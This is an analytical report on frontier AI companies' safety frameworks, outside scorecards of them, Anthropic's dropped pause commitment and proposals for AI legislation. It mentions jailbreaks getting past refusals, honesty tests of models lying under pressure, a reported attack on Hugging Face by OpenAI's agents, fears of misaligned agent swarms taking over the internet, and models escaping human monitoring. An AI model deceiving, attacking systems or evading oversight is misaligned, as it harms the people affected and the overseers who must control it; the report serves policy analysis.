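
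### Meta

Meta published the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 and called it "more rigorous" than the first. The second version adds loss of control to the chemical, biological and cyber risks that Meta already covered.

Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, writes scenarios that could lead to each one, and tests whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of them. In one cyber scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. If releasing a model could contribute to a scenario, Meta puts it at the High threshold and promises to release it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down to moderate. A model reaches the Critical threshold if merely continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if releasing it would uniquely enable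 one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

Meta sets numerical thresholds for some of its tests, which is rare. It starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is moderate at most. A puzzle counts as solved if any one of the ten attempts succeeds, so the limit is stricter than it looks. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model with only a 13% chance on each attempt would reach the limit, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. If a model reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as High and holds back the release until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a realistic corporate network.

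The biological example is more lenient. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests, Meta would require a refusal or a safe answer at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta says it may raise these minimums where the risk is greater.

In the February 2025 version, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model at the Critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. The new version drops that explicit promise. It says Meta will continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Meta may have given up less than the change of wording suggests, because another passage in the new version allows development to continue only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.

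Meta's promise to protect its model weights gets weaker as the danger grows. At High risk, it will add protections against theft and tampering, but at Critical risk it will do so only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

The main omission in Meta's framework is any independent say over releases. Either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, can approve a model. The board oversees compliance but has no vote on a release. Meta (2026) reported in July that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the High threshold before safeguards. The company released the model after its own teams concluded that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

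### xAI

In its framework of 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This fills a gap METR had found in an earlier version, the lack of conditions for halting development. xAI has also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, which already included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

But xAI took out the numbers that gave "acceptable" some meaning. Six months earlier, xAI (2025) had set two limits for releasing a model:

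- It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The honesty limit was very lax, and the restricted questions came from an internal test that outsiders could not repeat. Still, anyone could have run MASK and caught xAI exceeding its limit. The June version mentions "risk tiers" without listing them and no longer names the tests xAI uses to measure dangerous knowledge. xAI also dropped its list of steps its models must not help with in making a biological or chemical weapon.

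xAI had good reason to rewrite the part on cyberattacks. In December, it said its models were below the level of a human professional, so it relied on training and instructing them to refuse criminal requests. By June, it considered frontier models capable of giving attackers meaningful help, and it also described filters and monitoring.

The governance section is two sentences long and does not name anyone who decides whether a risk is acceptable. This is the framework's most serious omission, because the framework now depends on that decision.

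### The other seven frameworks

The entries below describe the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | Risks covered | Distinctive commitment | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Rates each dangerous ability on four levels, from low to critical | Numerical thresholds |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Applies safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold | Conditions for halting development |
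| G42 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Watches for help to people with only introductory biology, and plans measures for AI tools that design biological agents | Loss of control and automated AI research |
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | Will build detailed tests for these dangers before it releases frontier coding models | Conditions for withholding a release |
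| NVIDIA | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | Bases its risk rating on a model's use and autonomy as well as its abilities | Capability thresholds |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | Sets out when it will test models and when it will withhold them | Security of the weights |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | Concentrates on specific harms from the use of its models | Capability thresholds and any conditions for halting |

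Microsoft's and G42's frameworks include all nine elements that METR looked for, and Cohere's includes only four. A framework with all nine can still have problems in its wording. Microsoft puts a model at its lowest risk level for weapons of mass destruction if the model "does not respond" to questions about such attacks, or answers with public information. Under a literal reading, a model that could help but refuses would be low risk, although a jailbreak might get past the refusal. Microsoft also promises tests that draw out a model's full abilities, which may catch such a model.

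Cohere's narrow list of risks reflects a real disagreement with the larger developers. Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating models because it thinks the studies of those dangers use immature methods and often don't explain clearly how the harm would occur. Cohere deserves some credit for explaining its exclusions, which most companies don't do. But evidence about a danger that has not yet appeared will nearly always be immature, and frameworks are supposed to prepare for such dangers.

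Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had published no framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Of the four, only Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish one. A company with no public framework may still have an unpublished one, since companies that sign the EU's code must give a framework to the EU AI Office.

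### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which have managed serious risks for decades. They wrote 65 criteria in four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and how it governs the process. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score, and the criteria within a group have different weights.

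On each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it gives limited information, and 75% if it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider".

One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% because it described a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median for all twelve companies was 0%. The governance score is a weighted average of this and the other governance criteria, and Anthropic's was 49%. Anthropic's four group scores, 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, average 34%, the highest total of any company.

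The score doesn't depend on whether the officer has ever stopped a release. The second version of Meta's framework, published after the study, makes the company's Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out risk assessments. Meta would probably score better on this criterion today, even if the new text only described what someone there was already doing.

The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would average 54% by the study's calculation, three times the median. It would score 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analysing them, 54% for reducing them and 75% for governance.

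The biggest opportunity for improvement is in governance, where the median score was 20%. Companies can copy practices such as appointing a risk officer or running internal audits from banks, but seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit. Progress on risk analysis may be harder, because a company that combined the best existing commitments would still score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

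The scorers used a deliberately demanding standard and gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging whether it would work. An 18% score therefore does not mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. A company could score well for clear thresholds that were far too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also have better controls than it describes, or break the promises that earned it points, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had committed to share.

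Small differences in the totals mean little. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google DeepMind's text uses more discretionary phrases.

G42's third place needs more caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Even if the scorers did not favour G42, a company that takes SaferAI's advice is likely to write what SaferAI looks for. The scorers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them against the frameworks.

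The study is also out of date for companies that have since rewritten their frameworks. Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic has since replaced many of the policy's specific requirements with plans and "strong arguments".

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. Its Summer 2026 index uses 37 indicators in six areas, including the tests companies have run, harms from their products and protections for whistleblowers. The institute used a panel of seven graders, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

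The table sets its grades beside SaferAI's scores. A dash means that the grader did not assess the company.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Future of Life Institute: framework grade | Future of Life Institute: overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
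| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

The institute gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its text. OpenAI's average was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. Google DeepMind also got a C, with an average of 2.01.

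The two graders agree on the top two frameworks, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected. The institute's panel did its own grading.

The panel gave Anthropic the best framework grade for its detailed definitions, thresholds and threat models, and for its provisions on outside review. Yet one panellist wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both judgements can be right if the panel graded mainly on detail, because a company can describe a weaker commitment in detail.

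The panel liked Meta's threat modelling but criticised the company for not disclosing its thresholds. This criticism is only partly fair to the second version of Meta's framework, which gives some numerical limits but withholds the full details of its threat scenarios. The panel also objected that xAI gave nobody clear authority to act when a model exceeded a limit, which made the limits "effectively non-binding". Later that month, xAI removed its two numerical limits without naming a decision-maker. Its D grade therefore reflects an older framework, and the current one gives outsiders less to check.

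The framework grade also reflects more than the document itself. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D- each, though neither had published a framework, because it gave some credit for their dedicated safety teams and the commitments they had signed. Their grades were just below that of xAI, which had a framework.

The overall grades take more account of conduct. The institute grades companies' completed tests separately from the frameworks that promise them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for testing. OpenAI ranked highest of the three because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers, while Google DeepMind came slightly behind because it reported its results in less detail. Anthropic's lead on frameworks did not carry over to testing. Most of this evidence still comes from what companies choose to publish, and the institute acknowledges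 that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

The institute's campaigning is most visible in the area it calls information sharing. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that publishes everything but opposes such a ban could lose credit, lowering its overall grade but not its framework grade. Another is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so before the panel graded them, and the other four did not. No company appears to have responded publicly to its grade.

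## The case for frameworks that companies can revise

SaferAI's scorers gave more credit for firm promises ("we will") than for tentative ones ("we may consider"). But the people behind Anthropic's current policy think firm promises can make AI less safe when a company makes them years before it knows what keeping them will involve. They want a policy the company can carry out and can change when it turns out to be wrong. Anthropic acted on this view on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause.

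### What version 2.2 promised about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

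The detailed steps applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once:

1. Anthropic would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network.
2. If that failed, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
3. It would not train any model of equal or greater capability until it met the ASL-3 security standard, and would pause any training run that reached that level.

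Only the security standard could delay training. Poor filters against misuse could prevent Anthropic from releasing a model, but not from training a stronger one.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the month version 2.2 of its framework took effect. After that, the commitment to pause that mattered was the one for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 protections, including security against state hackers, but had not defined them. It promised to define them before it trained or deployed a model that reached the relevant threshold.

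A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed this exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe, and the second version extended it to any rival with weaker safeguards.

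### What replaced the promise

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | Withdraw the model, or pause training if security falls short | Delay only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, or when all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
| Security against state hackers | Required, at a minimum, once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
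| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when a model comes out | Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some internal models |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the ASL-3 protections already in use. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymous reporting of violations, limits on non-disparagement agreements and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its procedures.

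According to GovAI's analysis, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, both versions of Anthropic's framework were conditional on what rivals did. Anthropic previously committed to strong future safeguards but could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now commits to weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### The argument for the change

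The defence of version 3.0 comes down to four premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do, so no company can make it acceptable alone.
2. If a careful company pauses and others don't, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.
3. Tests cannot show clearly enough when a model has become dangerous for a threshold to work as a sharp line.
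4. An honest plan does more good than a promise the company will not keep.

If all four hold, a company should publish what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, publish separately what it thinks everyone should do, and revise both as it learns.

Few people dispute that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that a pause at one company does nothing about a dangerous model at another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further when he told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point* reports. That claim needs more support, because a pause does at least remove the risk from the company that pauses.

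The best-supported point in this argument is that thresholds are ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But Anthropic says the test results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

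Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea and later led Anthropic's rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old design assumed a single "risk line", early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough for a company to persuade governments to act. He says there are two lines in practice. A cautious company has to stop when it can no longer show that the risk is low, but it can't persuade anyone else until it can show that the risk is high. He expects models to spend a long time between the two, and thinks a company that paused there would mostly seem to be "crying wolf".

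Karnofsky also argues that the pause promise made it harder for Anthropic to judge its own models impartially. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required security in that time without pausing, potentially for years. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, this is a notable admission from someone who worked on the policy full time, and a reason to doubt any company's decision about whether its own models have crossed a threshold.

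A later event fits his argument. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required security against state hackers before the company could continue. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have declared this under the old rules, but it had much less to lose by doing so under the new ones.

Anthropic overstates how impossible its old requirements were to meet. Its announcement quotes RAND's view that "SL5", the highest level of security for model weights, is "currently not possible". For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, the old policy required at least ASL-4 security, which GovAI equates with RAND's level 4. Version 2.2 of the policy did warn that it might require more, but RAND's statement about level 5 does not show that level 4 was impossible.

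### A plan or a promise

GovAI compares three options open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise, paused when the time came and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception in the footnote, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. GovAI prefers the third option, although it at first reacted badly to the rewrite.

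The new policy does not remove the problem with the second course, because Anthropic can still rely on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It now has to make that argument in a Risk Report rather than a footnote, which is an improvement, but the temptation to make it is the same.

It seems odd for a company to cite its own unwillingness to keep a promise as a reason for withdrawing it, since the company decides whether to keep it. Karnofsky answers that he doesn't believe any frontier developer will pause or slow significantly on its own because of such a policy, so it's better to say so early. He also thinks using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies that they can scrap commitments as soon as those become inconvenient.

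But a promise can have some effect even if the company might break it. GovAI says Anthropic's old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation, and concludes that dropping it makes such a release more likely. GovAI worried less about this than others did, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Other critics, discussed in the next section, regard the change as a broken promise.

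Some press coverage suggested a less principled motive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, on the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of its models. But Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year earlier, and the dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy, which is a separate document. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the dispute prompted the rewrite, although commercial pressure in general may well have played a part.

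Karnofsky wants the policy to be somewhat difficult to revise, and says that a change that took a year of work was hardly made at will. Since then, Anthropic has revised the policy much faster, publishing four more versions by July. Not all the changes loosened it. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which it could not do under version 3.0.

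### What the frameworks have achieved so far

Anthropic credits its policy with three benefits, the first of which is internal pressure to finish safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers had to build the filters, but other teams had to fit them into the product, keep them cheap, handle customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner companies to run them too. A public goal gave all of them a reason to cooperate.

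This account of how a framework changes behaviour is plausible, but it comes from an insider, and we can't observe how Anthropic would have acted without a policy. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He thinks the security rules had mixed effects, because they concentrated work on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, and may have drawn effort away from ordinary security. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic settled this in version 2.2 by excluding them, in the same month that it switched on the safeguards. It argued that the threats at that level did not warrant such protection, but the change also made its target easier to meet.

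He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious and achievable. He expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews to push staff towards the Roadmap's goals, even without the threat of a pause. Anthropic finished its automated jailbreak-finding system almost three months early, which is some evidence for this, but one research project is weak evidence about goals that would cost the company revenue.

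Anthropic also claims that other companies imitated it. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight. Some companies also built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic wasn't the only influence, because METR was advising several developers at the time and governments obtained the Seoul commitments in 2024. Imitation can also weaken promises, and GovAI feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken theirs. Meta and xAI dropped specific commitments in the following months, though neither is known to have been imitating Anthropic.

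The third benefit is that voluntary frameworks give lawmakers a model. California, New York and the European Union have all begun to require developers to write and publish frameworks, and Anthropic says the voluntary ones helped inform those rules. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. But he says no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

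### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

This is the weakest of the four premises, and the one on which dropping the pause most depends. Anthropic's own text is cautious about it. Version 3.0 says that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe", and that this situation "has not yet arisen". For the pause to do more harm than good, several things would have to be true of the company's competitors:

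- At least one is close enough to take the lead before the pause ends.
- It keeps going, or speeds up, when the careful company stops.
- Its safeguards are so much worse that its lead adds more risk than the pause removes.
- Neither it nor any government takes the pause as a reason to act.

The closer a company's competitors are, the less time it can pause before they overtake it. Karnofsky's argument is mainly about a pause that could last years, during which a rival would very probably overtake Anthropic. It is much less convincing against a delay of a few weeks to finish a filter or fix a security hole. Anthropic accepts some short delays, such as its 14-day wait on new models. It could have dropped its open-ended promise to pause but kept one for short, achievable fixes. Instead, as GovAI notes, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still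 makes regardless of what its rivals do.

Most of the evidence on whether competitors would keep going if one company paused consists of predictions by people with a stake in the answer. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", but he doesn't name them. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

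A partial test began on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, citing an essay by Amodei, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. The pause shows that a leading developer can hold back products without a law requiring it. It is weaker evidence about who would take the lead, because a company that stops releasing models can keep building them, and a few days is too short to see how rivals respond.

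Another weakness in Anthropic's argument is that the developers with the weakest protections, which it warns would set the pace, are not necessarily the ones that would overtake it. The Future of Life Institute's summer grades put OpenAI and Google DeepMind only slightly behind Anthropic, and xAI far behind. These grades are rough measures, but they suggest that losing the lead to OpenAI would reduce safety much less than losing it to xAI.

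Karnofsky and GovAI disagree most sharply about whether a pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone. GovAI thinks it would be a credible signal that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, and could prompt others to address the collective problem. Karnofsky expected it to make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He was judging the politics of February 2026, and he accepts that a lone pause could be right in other circumstances. He has described what those might be in a private document, which outsiders can't use to judge Anthropic's decisions.

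Karnofsky also disagrees with part of the policy he helped to write. Version 3.0 describes the situation as a collective action problem, in which companies might all stop if each could trust the others to. Karnofsky doubts this because he thinks some competitors would rather race than accept a joint pause, so he expects little from Anthropic's promises to match careful rivals. If he's right, only governments can bring about a joint pause, however well companies word their voluntary promises. GovAI argues that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it has. It also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

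## The case that the frameworks do not bind, and the case for law

Some of the harshest critics of Anthropic's rewrite agree that the company was right to drop its promise to pause. They object that Anthropic made the promise, let people rely on it and then withdrew it. They conclude that a framework deserves no more trust than the company that wrote it. Legislatures could set the rules instead, but the Trump administration and some people in the industry think that would make things worse.

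### Promises the company can rewrite

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (1 April 2026) that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. A researcher might have joined Anthropic, or an official might have seen less need for a law, because the company had said it would stop, and a good reason for breaking the promise doesn't undo those decisions. Mowshowitz does thank Anthropic for announcing the change openly, which he thinks is much better than quietly editing the policy just before a release.

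Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, takes a similar view in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should never have published it and should be held accountable for breaking it.

Anthropic can answer that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the old footnote about rivals already allowed exceptions. Mowshowitz replies that the footnote applied only when a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can pass a threshold before any rival does, as long as it doesn't have a clear lead. He therefore rejects the view that the change was a natural revision of a living document.

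In a second post two days later, Mowshowitz argued that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the text at any time and decides for itself which safety arguments are strong. He says the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they forced Anthropic to take the expensive step or admit that it hadn't. Now, he says, the company only has to convince itself, which it can always do if enough money or prestige depends on the answer. He also worries that Anthropic no longer has to keep itself physically able to pause, so it might be unprepared if it ever wanted to.

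The policy requires an executive to approve significant releases, so Mowshowitz slightly overstates the case when he says that nothing in the policy stands between a model and its release. But the policy doesn't set a test that the model must pass first.

The damage may extend beyond Anthropic. One of the Future of Life Institute's graders thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

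The best reply is GovAI's point about reputation, and Anthropic did face hostile headlines and lose trust. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic's earlier commitments were very good for safety, because the company had a record of being reluctant to break them. That is a reason to regret losing them, but it also means a voluntary framework can influence a company.

Amodei says job candidates can also put pressure on companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this "a cool dynamic" but suspects that some candidates cite safety practices mainly to fit in. This pressure works best for things candidates can see, such as a published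 risk report, and would do little to influence a company's private decision that an argument is strong enough.

Anthropic's recent conduct supports both sides. The company delayed training its next model. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company can evidently be more cautious than its framework requires. But its leaders could have gone ahead without breaking any promise, so the public was depending on their judgement, as Mowshowitz says.

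### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei agrees that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called in June 2026 for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, a proposal that went further than President Trump's executive order on AI.

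By September, Amodei had concluded that AI progress itself had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

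He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks researchers would know how to use the extra time, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's September plan had three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. But he wrote that regulating all American frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow progress, because regulation would cover companies that refused to cooperate. Laws take time, so he wanted companies to set shared standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

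His November essay outlines a law with five parts, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained advanced models or used them internally.
2. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
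4. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Blocking powers and mandatory thresholds would change the most, because they would take the final decision away from the company's chief executive. The thresholds also resemble the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but would bind its rivals too.

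Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the law. He still opposes a full pause, because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the world would lose great benefits, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

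Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the audits and risk reports would have "teeth". He asks who would decide what a report must contain and whether it was good enough, and he doesn't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with Californian law and another for its own use. His doubt is the most serious objection to Amodei's proposal, because little would change if the law required "adequate" safeguards and the regulator accepted the company's view of what was adequate.

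Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, wants regulation but objects to the proposal, mainly because of Amodei's influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

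Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slowdown. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, so to oppose the pause he would have to rely on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

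### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a system that does what its developers intend might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

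They want the industry to agree on two principles, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One would limit AI's intelligence relative to people's, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The other would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as the models have grown more capable.

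OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). To calculate it, a tester averages −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next, and takes the exponential of the result. If the model always gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2.

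A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument than phrases such as "sufficiently minimize". But perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would first have to agree on both. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a system much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI would combine the threshold with other tests. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code.

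The proposal also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Until those details are settled, this is another voluntary commitment, though one that companies would share. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and a shared limit would not fix that unless each company could check the others.

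### The case against binding rules

OpenAI had proposed international standards for frontier AI two months earlier, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026). The standards would cover how to measure capabilities, how people should oversee automated AI research, and how to report and classify incidents. OpenAI argues that differences between national rules make it harder to compare risks and respond to threats that cross borders.

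OpenAI said its standards would not automatically create licensing, compulsory review before release, or required approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Infocom adds that national governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI also said that state laws and a federal framework could help regulate AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, so it was not arguing that binding rules are harmful. But its September proposal is much weaker than Amodei's on the central question of whether a government should be able to stop a release.

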